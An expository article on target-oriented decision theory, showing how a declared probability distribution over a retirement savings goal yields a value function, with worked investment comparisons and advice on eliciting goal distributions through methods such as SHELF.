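# Inferring a value function from a declared probability distribution over a goal

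## What it means to read a value function from a declared goal

In decision theory, a value function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, so that the average of those numbers ranks the choices. It describes what a person or an organisation wants when results are uncertain. Analysts can't observe this function directly, so they usually infer it from people's answers to questions about gambles. They can also try to infer it from a stated goal.

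Bordley, Tibiletti and Uberti (2015), in *A Target-Oriented Approach*, describe a woman choosing investments for her retirement, an example they reworked from earlier research on retirement advice. She does not know which investment she likes best, but she knows where she wants to retire and what living and housing cost there now, so she can forecast the wealth she will need. If she were certain of the forecast, she would pick the investment most likely to reach it. Because the cost of living may change, she treats the wealth she needs as a random quantity and picks the investment with the best chance of reaching it. Bordley and his co-authors conclude that once she has said how likely she thinks each possible level of the goal is, she has also supplied her value function without being asked for it.

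Organisations face the same kind of doubt. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) contrasts government contractors, who often have exact specifications to meet, with commercial firms, which must guess what their customers require.

### Options, goals and expected utility

Each investment is an *option*, an available choice described by the probabilities of its outcomes. Much of the literature calls this a *lottery*. The *goal*, or *target*, T is the level the outcome must reach to count as success. The *goal distribution*, G, is the set of probabilities the saver assigns to the possible values of T.

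One can draw a distribution in two ways. The *density*, g, is higher over the levels the saver thinks more likely, and the area under it between two levels is the probability that the target lies between them. The *cumulative distribution* adds up that area from the left, so its value at any level x is the probability that the target is x or less. For the saver, this is the probability that x would be enough.

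Suppose she gives 300,000 euros a 10% chance of being enough, 500,000 a 50% chance and 800,000 a 95% chance. A sure 500,000 then has a *success probability*, written P(X ≥ T), of 50%. An investment that pays either 300,000 or 800,000, with equal chances, has a success probability of 52.5%, the average of 10% and 95%. A *target-oriented agent*, who ranks options by their success probability, would choose the investment. This calculation assumes *independence of goal and option*, which means that she would learn nothing about how much she needs from seeing how the investment turned out.

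This is also how expected utility works. Schmeidler and Wakker, in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, define the expected utility of an act as the sum, over its possible consequences, of each consequence's probability times its utility. They trace the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and to a puzzle about a coin tossed until it lands heads. If the first head comes at toss k, the player wins 2 to the power k dollars. The average prize is infinite, since every possible length of the game adds one dollar to it, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money instead of the money itself. Two centuries later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between options meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximises the average of some function u over outcomes. This u is called a value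 function or a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.

The saver's value function u is the cumulative distribution function of her goal, which takes a couple of lines to prove. In *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, LiCalzi (1998) uses a small example to translate between the vocabularies of utility and targets. An economist would read u(100) as the utility of 100 euros, but it can also be read as the probability that the agent's target is no more than 100 euros.

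A value function is unique only up to scale and origin, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the saver's numbers are multiplied by 200 and reduced by 40, the sure sum scores 60 and the investment 65, so she still invests. Other transformations can change her choice. Taking square roots keeps the three amounts of money in the same order, but the sure sum now scores about 0.71 and the investment about 0.65, so she takes the sure sum. Economists call a value function *cardinal* when the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter, as they do here. A goal distribution already has a fixed scale, with 0 for an outcome that cannot be enough and 1 for an outcome that must be.

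### Risk aversion, the S-shape and loss aversion

An agent is risk averse if she would rather have an option's average outcome for certain than take the option. Equivalently, her value function is *concave*, meaning that each further euro adds less value than the one before. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, object that neither description explains why anyone would be risk averse, and they offer a reason in terms of probability. The value function is the cumulative distribution of the target, so its slope at any point is the target's density there. It is therefore concave when the density falls as outcomes increase, so that lower targets are more likely than higher ones.

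A second saver has modest plans and thinks 100,000 euros would be enough with probability 40%, 200,000 with probability 65% and 300,000 with probability 80%. A fair coin toss that would turn a sure 200,000 into either 100,000 or 300,000 lowers her chance of success from 65% to 60%, so she declines it.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this sort of benchmark pessimistic and joke that the risk-averse agent believes in Murphy's Law. "Pessimistic" fits one of their readings, in which the benchmark is what the agent would get by walking away from the choice. It fits a retirement goal less well, because a low target is easier for the saver to meet. Bordley and LiCalzi call the same shape "conservative", which applies more widely.

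Prospect theory has a different curve. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the theory in 1979 to explain experiments in which people departed from expected utility. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, and each extra euro gained or lost has less effect as the total gain or loss grows. That makes the value function *S-shaped*, convex (steepening) below the reference point and concave above it. People also show *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss lowers value by more than an equal gain raises it.

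A density with a single peak produces an S-shaped value function. LiCalzi puts the reference point at the peak, which is the most likely target. Someone far below the peak gains little from the next euro, but each euro brings her closer to the levels where her target probably lies, so a gamble can raise her chance of success. Someone above the peak has more to lose than to gain. On LiCalzi's account, loss aversion is the judgement that targets just below the peak are more likely than targets just above it. He warns that the evidence for risk seeking over losses is weaker than the evidence for loss aversion and for risk aversion over gains.

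The translation covers only part of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky also let people distort probabilities, and no choice of u can represent that. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions permit both S-shaped and concave curves, so a concave curve is not a sign of rationality, and risk aversion is an extra assumption. Bordley and colleagues nevertheless pair concave curves with "Econs" and S-shaped ones with "Humans", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's names for perfectly consistent agents and ordinary people.

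In expected utility theory, a single curve represents an agent's whole attitude to risk. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, points to rival models, the rank-dependent family, that separate the declining usefulness of money from a concern with the probabilities of good and bad outcomes. A goal distribution doesn't separate the two, so if the saver dislikes risk for reasons unrelated to where her target lies, her declaration won't capture them.

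### Why ask for a goal at all

The standard way to find someone's value function is to ask about imaginary gambles. In the usual form, which Bordley and LiCalzi describe, the analyst fixes a best and a worst outcome, say a million euros and nothing. The analyst then asks the saver for the probability p at which she would be indifferent between 500,000 for certain and a gamble that pays the million with probability p and nothing otherwise. Her answer is u(500,000). The analyst repeats the question for other amounts and joins the points.

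People can find this hard because the saver has to imagine a hypothetical bet and find the exact point at which she stops caring which side she gets. Bordley and LiCalzi argue that such questions require an understanding of both cardinal utility and probability, while questions about a target require only an understanding of probability. They suggest letting the agent draw the target's density freehand and then adding up the area under it.

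They also see a difference in what the number refers to. The p in the gamble question is a probability only in form, because it refers to no event that anyone could observe. The probability that 500,000 will be enough does refer to an event, so outside evidence can bear on it. A saver who sees a good forecast of rents has a reason to redraw her curve, and an adviser can tell her so without presuming to correct her tastes.

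It is unclear how much easier the questions become. Bordley and LiCalzi mention a potential for simpler assessment, but their paper contains no experiment comparing the two methods, and many people are bad at stating probabilities.

### Where the idea came from

The rule of ranking options by their chance of reaching a *fixed* level dates back at least to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930, according to Manski (1986), *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a working paper that became a journal article, Manski (1988). Manski also reports Kenneth Arrow's 1951 observation that the rule is a case of expected utility, with a value function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the critical level. He suspects that economists found this step function too dull to study closely. It is certainly a crude description of the retirement saver, since it gives wealth one euro short of the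 goal the same value as destitution. Uncertainty about the critical level smooths the step into a curve.

Karl Borch came to the smooth version through insurance. His 1966 paper, *A Utility Function Derived from a Survival Game*, starts with a firm that must close if its capital falls below zero, and derives the firm's utility function from the dividend policy that pays its owners best before ruin. Bordley and colleagues read his 1968 article on ruin as showing that choosing the insurance prospect with the highest probability of survival is equivalent to maximising expected utility.

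Berhold (1973), in *The Use of Distribution Functions to Represent Utility Functions*, wanted to make calculations easier. An increasing utility function with an upper and a lower bound has the mathematical form of a cumulative distribution, so he could apply what statisticians already knew about such distributions. He used these results to calculate *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts that an agent values as highly as given options, for several pairings of bell-shaped and exponential curves.

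Castagnoli and Li Calzi generalized the result in 1996, apparently without building on either man, since LiCalzi calls the three contributions mutually independent. They showed that an agent who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, with a continuous and bounded utility function, ranks options as if by their probability of doing at least as well as a random benchmark that is independent of them all. They left open what the benchmark stands for. It might be the value of opting out of the decision, a survival threshold that the agent knows only roughly, or a standard of what someone in her position can fairly expect. They admit that none of the three wholly convinces them. The retirement saver is an example of the roughly known threshold, and a more persuasive one than any they gave.

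Bordley and LiCalzi then extended the result to Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, in which the probabilities of the outcomes are the agent's own judgements. They also made "target" the working term.

All this work on axioms starts from preferences and shows that if an agent chooses consistently, some target would account for her choices, whether or not she has ever thought of one. In their 2015 note, Bordley and colleagues instead start from a target that the agent declares and conclude that the declaration elicits her utility function. They recommend a flexible family of distributions for this purpose but report no trial with real savers.

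### What a declaration could identify

A quantity is *identified* when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Suppose a café receipt for two coffees and a cake totals 11 euros. The price of a coffee is not identified, because coffee at 3 euros and cake at 5 fit the total as well as coffee at 4 and cake at 3. If a second receipt shows a total of 8 euros for one coffee and one cake, then a coffee must cost 3 euros, assuming the café did not change its prices between the two receipts.

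The saver's declaration identifies her value function if she chooses investments to maximise her probability of meeting her target, if that target is independent of her investments, and if she acts on the distribution she states. Her choices alone cannot show whether the first condition holds. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that an agent who maximises expected utility and an agent who maximises the chance of meeting an independent target are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that the two accounts predict the same choices in every case.

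The 2015 claim raises the practical question of how to recover the value function, including what to ask the saver, how to turn a handful of answers into a curve, and how to check that curve against her later choices. A harder problem is that even a careful, honest declaration leaves some questions open, such as whether reaching the goal is worth as much to her when the goal is high as when it is low.

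## Turning a goal distribution into a value function

The proof that the saver's value function is the cumulative distribution of her target needs only the ordinary rules for adding and conditioning probabilities.

### From success probability to expected utility

Let an option X have outcomes x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. It meets the target if it pays x₁ and the target is no higher than x₁, or if it pays x₂ and the target is no higher than x₂, and so on down the list. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities add up:

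P(X ≥ T) = p₁ P(T ≤ x₁ | X = x₁) + … + pₙ P(T ≤ xₙ | X = xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each conditional probability is the chance that an outcome meets the target once we know the option produced it. So far the equation holds for any option and any target, whether or not they are independent.

Independence of goal and option enters at the next step, and nowhere else. If the outcome carries no news about the target, then learning it leaves the probabilities for T where they were, and P(T ≤ x₁ | X = x₁) is simply P(T ≤ x₁), which is G(x₁). The same goes for every other outcome, so

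P(X ≥ T) = p₁ G(x₁) + … + pₙ G(xₙ)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of X for an agent whose value function is G. If the outcomes form a continuum, the sum becomes an integral. Write F for the option's own cumulative distribution, so that F(x) is the chance that it pays x or less. Then

P(X ≥ T) = ∫ P(T ≤ x | X = x) dF(x) = ∫ G(x) dF(x)

where dF(x) is the weight that the option places on outcomes near x. De Santis, Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2013), in *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and Generalized Stochastic Precedence*, give the argument in this form for an investor who wants money only to buy a particular good, such as a house, whose price is still uncertain. If that price moves with the investment, the conditional probability no longer equals G and can differ from one option to the next.

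With independence, u = G, so differences in utility are also probabilities. For sums x < y, u(y) − u(x) is the probability that the target is above x and at most y. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe this as measuring utility with a "probability rod", where a difference in utility is a strength of belief.

Whether an outcome meets the target depends only on which of the two is larger. A saver could therefore measure both her wealth and her target in dollars, logarithms of euros or years of living costs without changing any probability of success.

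The sign ≥ counts just reaching the target as success. LiCalzi notes that this convention affects the result only if the option and the target have a positive probability of being exactly equal. Suppose a saver thinks there is a 30% chance that she will need exactly 500,000, perhaps because a seller has quoted that price for a flat, and she is considering a bond that pays exactly 500,000. The convention then affects how she values the bond, but it would make no difference if her target had a smooth density.

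### A choice between two investments

Suppose the saver describes her target with a normal distribution that has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. All amounts are in thousands of euros. Option A pays 520 for sure. Option B pays 400 or 700 with equal chances, so its average is 550.

To find G at any outcome, she counts how many standard deviations it lies from the mean and looks up the normal distribution.

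| Outcome | Standard deviations from the mean target | G(x), the chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.0 | 0.159 |
| 520 | +0.2 | 0.579 |
| 700 | +2.0 | 0.977 |

Option A has a success probability of 0.579. Option B's is 0.568, which is half of 0.159 plus half of 0.977. She takes A, although B pays 30 more on average.

Falling from 520 to 400 lowers her probability of success by 0.421, while moving up from 520 to 700 raises it by only 0.398. The increase is larger in money, 180 compared with 120, but much of it covers levels where her target is unlikely to be.

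B's certainty equivalent is the sure amount x with the same success probability as B, so G(x) = 0.568. This gives x of about 517, which is 0.171 standard deviations above the mean. She would accept any sure sum above 517 in place of B, including the 520 that A offers.

One can check the figure for B by sorting the cases by target instead of by outcome. With probability 0.159 the target is 400 or less, and B is certain to meet it. With probability 0.819 the target is between 400 and 700, and B meets it half the time. In the remaining cases B fails. The total is 0.159 + 0.409 = 0.568, as before.

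Improving B's good outcome does little to change her choice, even though the choice looks close. That outcome would have to rise from 700 to about 864 before she switched to B. If A paid 521 instead of 520, no increase would be enough, because the second half of B's score can rise only from 0.977 to 1, which would bring B to 0.579 against 0.583 for A. An agent who only wants to meet a target puts no value on any money left over. That may be a fair description of someone saving for retirement, or it may mean that she has left something she cares about out of her target, such as an inheritance for her children.

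The spread of an option does not settle its score either. Consider a third investment, C, whose outcome follows a normal distribution with B's mean of 550 and B's standard deviation of 150. De Santis and colleagues give a formula for comparing two normal quantities. When the two are independent, the success probability is the normal distribution function evaluated at

(mean of X − mean of T) / √(variance of X + variance of T)

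For C this is 50 divided by about 180, or 0.277, so its success probability is 0.609 and its certainty equivalent is about 528. C therefore ranks first, A second and B third. An adviser who knew only the means and standard deviations of B and C could not have distinguished between them.

No single fixed target can replace the whole distribution, because the equivalent fixed target changes with the option. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility*, define an option's *aspiration equivalent* as the fixed target that the option would meet with a probability equal to its expected utility. It is about 508 for C and about 492 for a similar investment with a mean of 450.

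### The density as marginal utility

The density g is the slope of G, so it is also the saver's *marginal utility*, the value to her of one more euro. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that an agent who sketches the density of her target is sketching her marginal utility.

An extra thousand euros helps the saver only if her target lies within that next thousand. It raises her chance of success by about 0.40 percentage points at 500, where the density peaks, and by about 0.05 points at 700. She therefore values the extra thousand about seven times as much at 500 as at 700, and explaining this difference requires no separate assumption about the declining usefulness of money.

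Risk aversion depends on how fast this slope changes. The usual measure is *absolute risk aversion*, minus the second derivative of the value function divided by the first:

−u″(x) / u′(x) = −g′(x) / g(x)

Where the density g is above zero, the measure is positive if g is falling, which means the agent is risk averse, and negative if g is rising, which means she is risk seeking. If g is flat over a range, she is risk neutral towards gambles that stay within that range.

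Dividing by g means the saver doesn't need to make the area under her density equal 1. If she draws the density twice as tall as it should be, both g and g′ double and their ratio stays the same, so her attitude to risk depends on the shape of the drawing. The choice of horizontal axis does matter. Changing euros to logarithms of euros leaves her success probabilities the same but reshapes the density, so measuring her aversion to risks in euros requires a density drawn over euros.

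For the normal target in the example, the measure has a simple form:

−g′(x) / g(x) = (x − 500) / 100²

Her absolute risk aversion is zero at 500, positive above it and negative below. At 700 it is 0.02 per thousand euros. Abbas and Matheson interpret such values with a standard approximation, in which an option's certainty equivalent is roughly its mean minus half its variance times the absolute risk aversion. A coin toss between 680 and 720 has a variance of 400, so the approximation puts its certainty equivalent at 696, which is 4 below the mean. A direct calculation from G gives 696.1. Around 300, where the density is rising, a coin toss between 280 and 320 is worth about 304 to her, more than its mean.

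The approximation is inaccurate for wide gambles. Applied to option B using the saver's risk aversion at 550, it gives a certainty equivalent of about 494 instead of 517. B's outcomes lie on both sides of the peak, and the saver is risk seeking on one side and risk averse on the other, so a single measure of risk aversion can't describe both. Using G directly is safer for choices of this size.

### From any bounded value function to a target

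An analyst can also turn a value function into a goal distribution. Suppose the analyst has obtained someone's value function u by asking about gambles, without mentioning a goal. If u is bounded, increasing and right-continuous, then rescaling it gives the cumulative distribution of a target that is independent of every option. Right-continuous means that if u jumps at some outcome, that outcome gets the higher value.

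The rescaling is the easy part. Let m be the greatest lower bound of u and M its least upper bound, and define

G(x) = (u(x) − m) / (M − m)

G is u shifted and stretched, so it ranks options the same way. It runs from 0 to 1, never falls and is right-continuous, so it is a cumulative distribution function. Where u is flat, the target has zero probability of occurring. Only a constant u must be excluded, because it describes an agent who doesn't care about outcomes and would make the denominator zero.

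The last step is to construct a target T with distribution G. A device independent of the options draws a number y uniformly between 0 and 1, and T is the smallest outcome x for which G(x) ≥ y, which exists because G is right-continuous. Then T ≤ x exactly when y ≤ G(x), which happens with probability G(x), so T has distribution G. Because the device is independent of the options, T is too, and the earlier derivation gives P(X ≥ T) = ∫ G(x) dF(x) for each option.

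For example, suppose an agent values wealth between 0 and 900 by its square root. Rescaling gives G(x) = √x / 30, since the square root of 900 is 30. The device draws y and sets the target at 900y². Half of the time, y is below 0.5 and the target is below 225. The agent makes the same choices as someone who believes she has an even chance of needing no more than 225.

The construction does not require her to have such a belief. The target comes from a random number generator, so its independence is guaranteed. Bordley and LiCalzi therefore see no restriction in moving from a utility function to a target, but advise more care in moving from a target to a utility function. A real retirement target depends on rents and prices, which may also affect the investments, so the independence of the saver's target from the investments is a factual assumption that could be false.

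Abbas and Matheson accept the mathematics but not the interpretation. They also rescale the value function to run from 0 to 1, but they treat its values as "preference probabilities", the answers to the standard gamble questions. They think these answers express what the person wants, and that an analyst should keep them separate from her beliefs about events. That seems right for an agent whose value function came from gamble questions, like the agent with the square root. It is less convincing for the saver, who began with a belief about what she would need. Bordley (2018), in *Elicitation in Target-Oriented Utility*, takes her case as the model and asks the analyst to identify a benchmark, then use data to describe the uncertainty in it.

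### Known odds and personal probabilities

The converse turns any theorem that yields a bounded expected utility into a theorem about targets. In 1996, Castagnoli and Li Calzi applied it to options with known probabilities, such as bets on a roulette wheel. The outcomes of these options are sums of money in an interval with a lowest and a highest value. Castagnoli and Li Calzi assume that the agent can compare any two options and that her preferences are transitive (if she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, she ranks X above Z) and continuous (small changes in an option do not make her preferences jump).

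They also need the *independence axiom*. If the agent is indifferent between two options, she must stay indifferent when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third option. Despite its name, this axiom concerns her preferences and is separate from the independence of goal and option.

Together these conditions yield a continuous, bounded value function, and hence a target. A target-oriented agent with an independent target automatically satisfies the axiom. If a device gives her X with probability 0.7 and Z otherwise, her chance of success is 0.7 times her chance with X plus 0.3 times her chance with Z. Replacing X with an option that has the same chance of success as X doesn't change the total.

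The saver's investments don't come with known odds, so she has to judge their probabilities herself. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) cover her situation using Savage's theory, in which an option assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms P1 to P6 behaves as if she had a single set of probabilities for the states and maximised expected utility with them. Bordley and LiCalzi keep those probabilities but reinterpret the utility function. In their version, an agent who satisfies the same axioms ranks options by P(X ≥ T), where T is an independent target whose distribution is unique once the worst consequence scores 0 and the best scores 1.

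Savage's consequences can be non-monetary, such as towns to retire to, as long as the agent can rank them. Meeting the target then means getting a town at least as good as some uncertain standard. Bordley and LiCalzi assume a finite number of consequences, so the utility function is automatically bounded. For infinitely many, they cite a 1970 proof by Peter Fishburn that it is still bounded. That case needs a seventh axiom, P7, to extend the result to all options.

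### Value functions without bounds

Economists often use value functions that have no upper limit, and these have no proper goal distribution. The simplest is u(x) = x, for an agent who maximises average wealth. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the matching target would have to be equally likely at every level up to infinity. The area under such a density is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled to 1. The square root has the same problem if wealth has no upper limit.

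Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that unbounded value functions cause problems even within expected utility theory. In a variant of the coin-tossing game that puzzled Bernoulli, a first head at toss k pays 4 to the power k euros. For an agent with square-root utility, each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A second game that always pays one euro more is plainly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so the calculation can't rank the two. An unbounded value function therefore either leaves some options unranked or serves as shorthand for something more limited.

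Their repair takes the second view. Any realistic set of outcomes has a lowest value a and a highest value b, and within that range they define

u*(x) = (u(x) − u(a)) / (u(b) − u(a))

with 0 for anything below a and 1 for anything above b. If u is already the distribution of a proper target, this is the probability that the target is no higher than x, given that it lies between a and b. If u is unbounded, the formula still produces a proper distribution. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call the result a conditional distribution, and compare the unbounded original to the "improper" distributions that Bayesian statisticians use as convenient stand-ins when they have little information about a quantity.

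The numbers depend on the range. For example, the same square-root agent might now choose between 324 for sure and a coin toss between 100 and 900.

| Range of outcomes | Score of the sure 324 | Score of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100 to 900 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 3,600 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

She prefers the coin toss in every row, and its certainty equivalent is always 400, because each row only shifts and stretches the same function. But no single score can be read as her belief. The sure 324 has a 60% chance of being enough on one range and a 30% chance on another, and the chance falls towards zero as the top of the range rises.

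With a bounded value function, by contrast, scores converge as the range widens. Abbas and Matheson use an exponential value function with an absolute risk aversion of 0.03 per dollar on a range from 0 to 200 dollars, which gives 100 dollars a score of 0.953. Doubling the top of the range to 400 dollars lowers that score only to 0.950, because hardly any of the target's probability lies above 200 dollars.

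The saver with the normal target can use the same formula for convenience. On the range from 400 to 700, option A scores 0.514 and option B scores exactly 0.5, since B's two outcomes are now the worst and the best, so A still ranks higher. A's score is also the probability used in the standard gamble. She would be indifferent between 520 for sure and a gamble with a 51.4% chance of 700 and otherwise 400, but B gives her only a 50% chance of 700.

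The range has to contain every outcome of every option being compared. Suppose she adds an investment that pays 300 or 700 with equal chances but keeps the range from 400 to 700. Both 300 and 400 score 0, so the new investment ties with B, although B is better. On her original scale, 300 has a 2% chance of being enough and 400 has a 16% chance. Starting the range at 300 restores the difference.

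## How to ask for the goal distribution

The saver's normal curve, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 (in thousands of euros), has so far been taken as given. In practice, an adviser has to build it from the saver's answers. Because the curve is also her value function, a badly worded question misleads the adviser about both what the saver wants and what she believes.

Most of the useful research comes from *expert elicitation*, the practice of turning a specialist's knowledge of an unknown quantity into a probability distribution. One of the leading protocols is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), by Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) gives the reasons for its steps. Here the saver is the specialist, and the unknown quantity is the wealth she will need.

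### Fixing the scale and the range

"Wealth" could mean before or after tax, with or without her flat, in today's money or in the money of her retirement year. SHELF requires a written definition that everyone accepts before anyone gives a number. Bordley and LiCalzi cite evidence that people confuse nominal and real sums. They suggest letting an agent state her target in real terms and her expected wage in nominal terms if she finds that easier, then showing her how to correct for inflation. The target and the options have to end up on the same scale.

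The adviser checks that the range covers every option's outcomes, but she should not show the saver the investments or their outcomes until the interview is over. People tend to raise their targets when they see a promising option and lower them when the options are poor.

Numbers printed on the form can also influence her answers, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. O'Hagan asked people on his training courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. He randomised which question came first, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw the 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions.

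A small push of this kind can reverse the ranking of the saver's options. Her curve puts option A, the sure 520, only about one percentage point ahead of option B, the coin toss between 400 and 700. If a high first number raises her mean to 505, B is slightly ahead, and with a mean of 520, B leads by 0.540 to 0.500.

SHELF's remedy is to take every number from the person answering. She first gives a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. The fitted curve will then give any outcome above her upper bound a score close to 1, and any outcome below her lower bound a score close to 0.

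The saver also needs the evidence in front of her. People give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, so one friend who ran out of money at 80 may influence her more than all the rent figures. SHELF facilitators therefore compile a dossier beforehand. Hers might include local rents, her pension statement and care home fees.

### Asking whether a sum would be enough

The target is the smallest amount that would be enough, so a good question is: "If you retired with 500,000 euros in today's money, how likely is it that this would be enough for the life you have described?" This is better than asking how much she expects to have, which would produce a forecast of her savings, or how much she would like, which would produce a wish.

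Suppose the adviser asks her what she expects to have, hears an answer that fits a normal distribution with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 150, and uses it as her target. A then scores 0.421 and B scores 0.500, so the adviser recommends B. Her needs have not changed, but the adviser has recorded her expectation instead of her target.

Bordley and LiCalzi's examples describe goals in terms of what would be enough. One agent states the income he feels he needs for a satisfactory standard of living. Three executives put the minimum acceptable pre-tax profit at 8% to 12%, 9% to 11%, and 10% to 14%. Bordley and LiCalzi expect the executives to then argue about why 8% might be enough or why 10% is essential. But the executives give no probabilities with their ranges, so an analyst could not yet draw a curve from them.

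In an organisation, the question must also specify whose goal it is about. Members of a university department may share the goal of making it excellent, or each may want to promote their own reputation. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that the same curve expresses an opinion about what the group needs if the goal is shared, and a personal preference if it is not. They also make "excellence" checkable by defining it as a place among the top five in a national ranking. When the goal is shared, people using SHELF write down their answers privately before any discussion, so that junior members commit themselves before hearing the boss.

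### Four ways to collect the answers

The table shows what the saver would answer in four formats if her target followed the normal curve and she gave 250 and 750 as her bounds.

| Format | What the adviser asks | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | Which sum is as likely as not to be enough? Which sums split each half into two equally likely parts? | 500, then 433 and 567 |
| Probabilities at fixed levels | How likely is it that 417 would be enough? That you would need more than 583? | 20% each |
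| Counters in bins | Spread 20 counters over ten equal bins from 250 to 750 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Drawn density | Sketch a curve that is higher where your requirement is more likely to lie | A bell centred on 500 |

To give quantiles under SHELF, the saver states her bounds first, then her median (the sum with an even chance of being enough), and then the quartiles on either side of it. O'Hagan argues that the two bounds bias her choice of median in opposite directions, so their effects should roughly cancel. A variant uses tertiles, the two sums that divide the range into three equally likely parts, which for her would be 457 and 543.

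*The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, gives scripts for the SHELF formats. The expert slides a divider until she would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side of it. For the fixed-level format, the analyst picks the two levels two thirds of the way from each bound to the median, which are 417 and 583 here.

The scripts have the analyst ask for the most likely value, to avoid confusing people with the word "median". The two are the same on a symmetric curve, but a retirement target may well have a longer tail on the high side, because costs can overrun by more than they can fall short. If the median were 500 and the tail moderately long (a lognormal curve with a spread of 0.3 on the log scale), the most likely value would be about 457. An analyst who entered 457 as the median would give that sum a 50% chance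 of being enough, when the chance on the original curve is 38%. The analyst can avoid this error by asking for the sum that is as likely to be too little as to be enough.

People need practice with quantiles. In a Dstl trial in 2011, four analysts practised by estimating the road distance between Wembley Stadium in London and Old Trafford in Manchester. They found the session worthwhile but said they had struggled at first to understand what the quartiles were. The European Food Safety Authority tried a remote version with written instructions, and O'Hagan reports that the experts' answers showed they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them. A practice question about something harmless, such as a distance, takes little effort and helps prevent such misunderstandings.

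Placing counters in bins is easier, but O'Hagan advises against it because people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever bins they see. He asked course participants to predict China's medal total at the next summer Olympics. Some had a single bin for fewer than 60 medals and gave it 7.7% on average. Others had two bins covering the same range and gave them an average of 10.4% combined. The sample was small, but the result fits older experiments. If a saver described her goal this way, extra bins at the bottom of the scale would make modest sums look more adequate than she thinks they are. An even spread would also push her value function towards a straight line, making her look closer to risk neutral than she is.

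O'Hagan also complains that people arrange counters to make a pleasing shape, so an analyst should question the neat pyramid in the table. The counters are coarse as well. With 20 of them, each is worth five percentage points, while A and B differ by about one point.

Bordley and LiCalzi's suggestion to let the agent draw the density has some indirect support. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment by Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild in which people gave a whole distribution through a graphical interface. Statistics calculated from those distributions were more accurate than the statistics people gave directly. But the interface collected frequencies, so it was closer to placing counters than to drawing a freehand curve.

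A newer method replaces the drawing with sliders. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, a representative sample of Americans stated the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then moved two sliders to set the mean and variance of a curve on the screen. This is quick, but it has two drawbacks for goals. It commits the saver to one family of curves before she has said anything about shape. It also relies on the variance, and Dstl's review of the psychology concludes that people judge proportions, medians and most likely values well but have trouble with variances and tails. Dstl cautions that the participants in those experiments were looking at data, such as a grid of red and blue squares, while experts in a real elicitation have no dataset to look at, and the saver has none either.

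### Reading the answers back

Once the analyst has fitted a curve, the adviser should tell the saver what it implies. In Dstl's scripts, the expert considers why the truth is unlikely to be as low as the 5th percentile or as high as the 95th. For the saver these percentiles are about 336 and 664, so the adviser can say, "Your answers give a one in twenty chance that 336 would be enough, and a one in twenty chance that you would need more than 664."

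SHELF also tests the outer bounds. The facilitator asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. The bounds can stand if she would assume the report was mistaken, but she should widen them if she could believe it. The saver might imagine meeting someone on 240 who lives in her chosen town exactly as she plans to.

It also helps to read back the differences between points on the curve. Her curve gives a 34% chance of needing between 500 and 600 and a 14% chance of needing between 600 and 700. When she hears this in words, she may think the drop is too steep.

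She should revise an answer when the probability looks wrong to her. If she accepts all the probabilities and dislikes only the investment they lead to, the adviser should write that down and leave the curve alone, because if she adjusts the curve until it ranks B first, it is no longer evidence about how much she needs.

### One person, several curves

The format of a question can change the answer even when the belief stays the same. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) compared questions that used bins with questions that used scenarios in a large survey of American households. The same people gave noticeably different distributions for inflation under the two designs. The difference was smaller for unemployment. The researchers suspect that the bins themselves suggest answers.

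Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared two on-screen formats in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. People either stacked units of probability over the possible outcomes, using the Distribution Builder, or set a slider for each bin. The Distribution Builder gave more accurate distributions, although results were mixed when the true distribution had a long right tail. Slider users were more likely to start at the lowest bin and put too much probability at the bottom of the scale.

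In most surveys that would be an ordinary measurement error, but with a goal it distorts the inferred preferences, because too much probability on low targets makes the saver look risk averse. The exception is also a problem, because one might expect a retirement target to have a long right tail.

Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily remove such effects. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) finds that reports depend on a default that the question design puts in people's minds, even though this default gives no information about the answer. He finds the effect in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official inflation expectations, even with payments that should reward honest reports.

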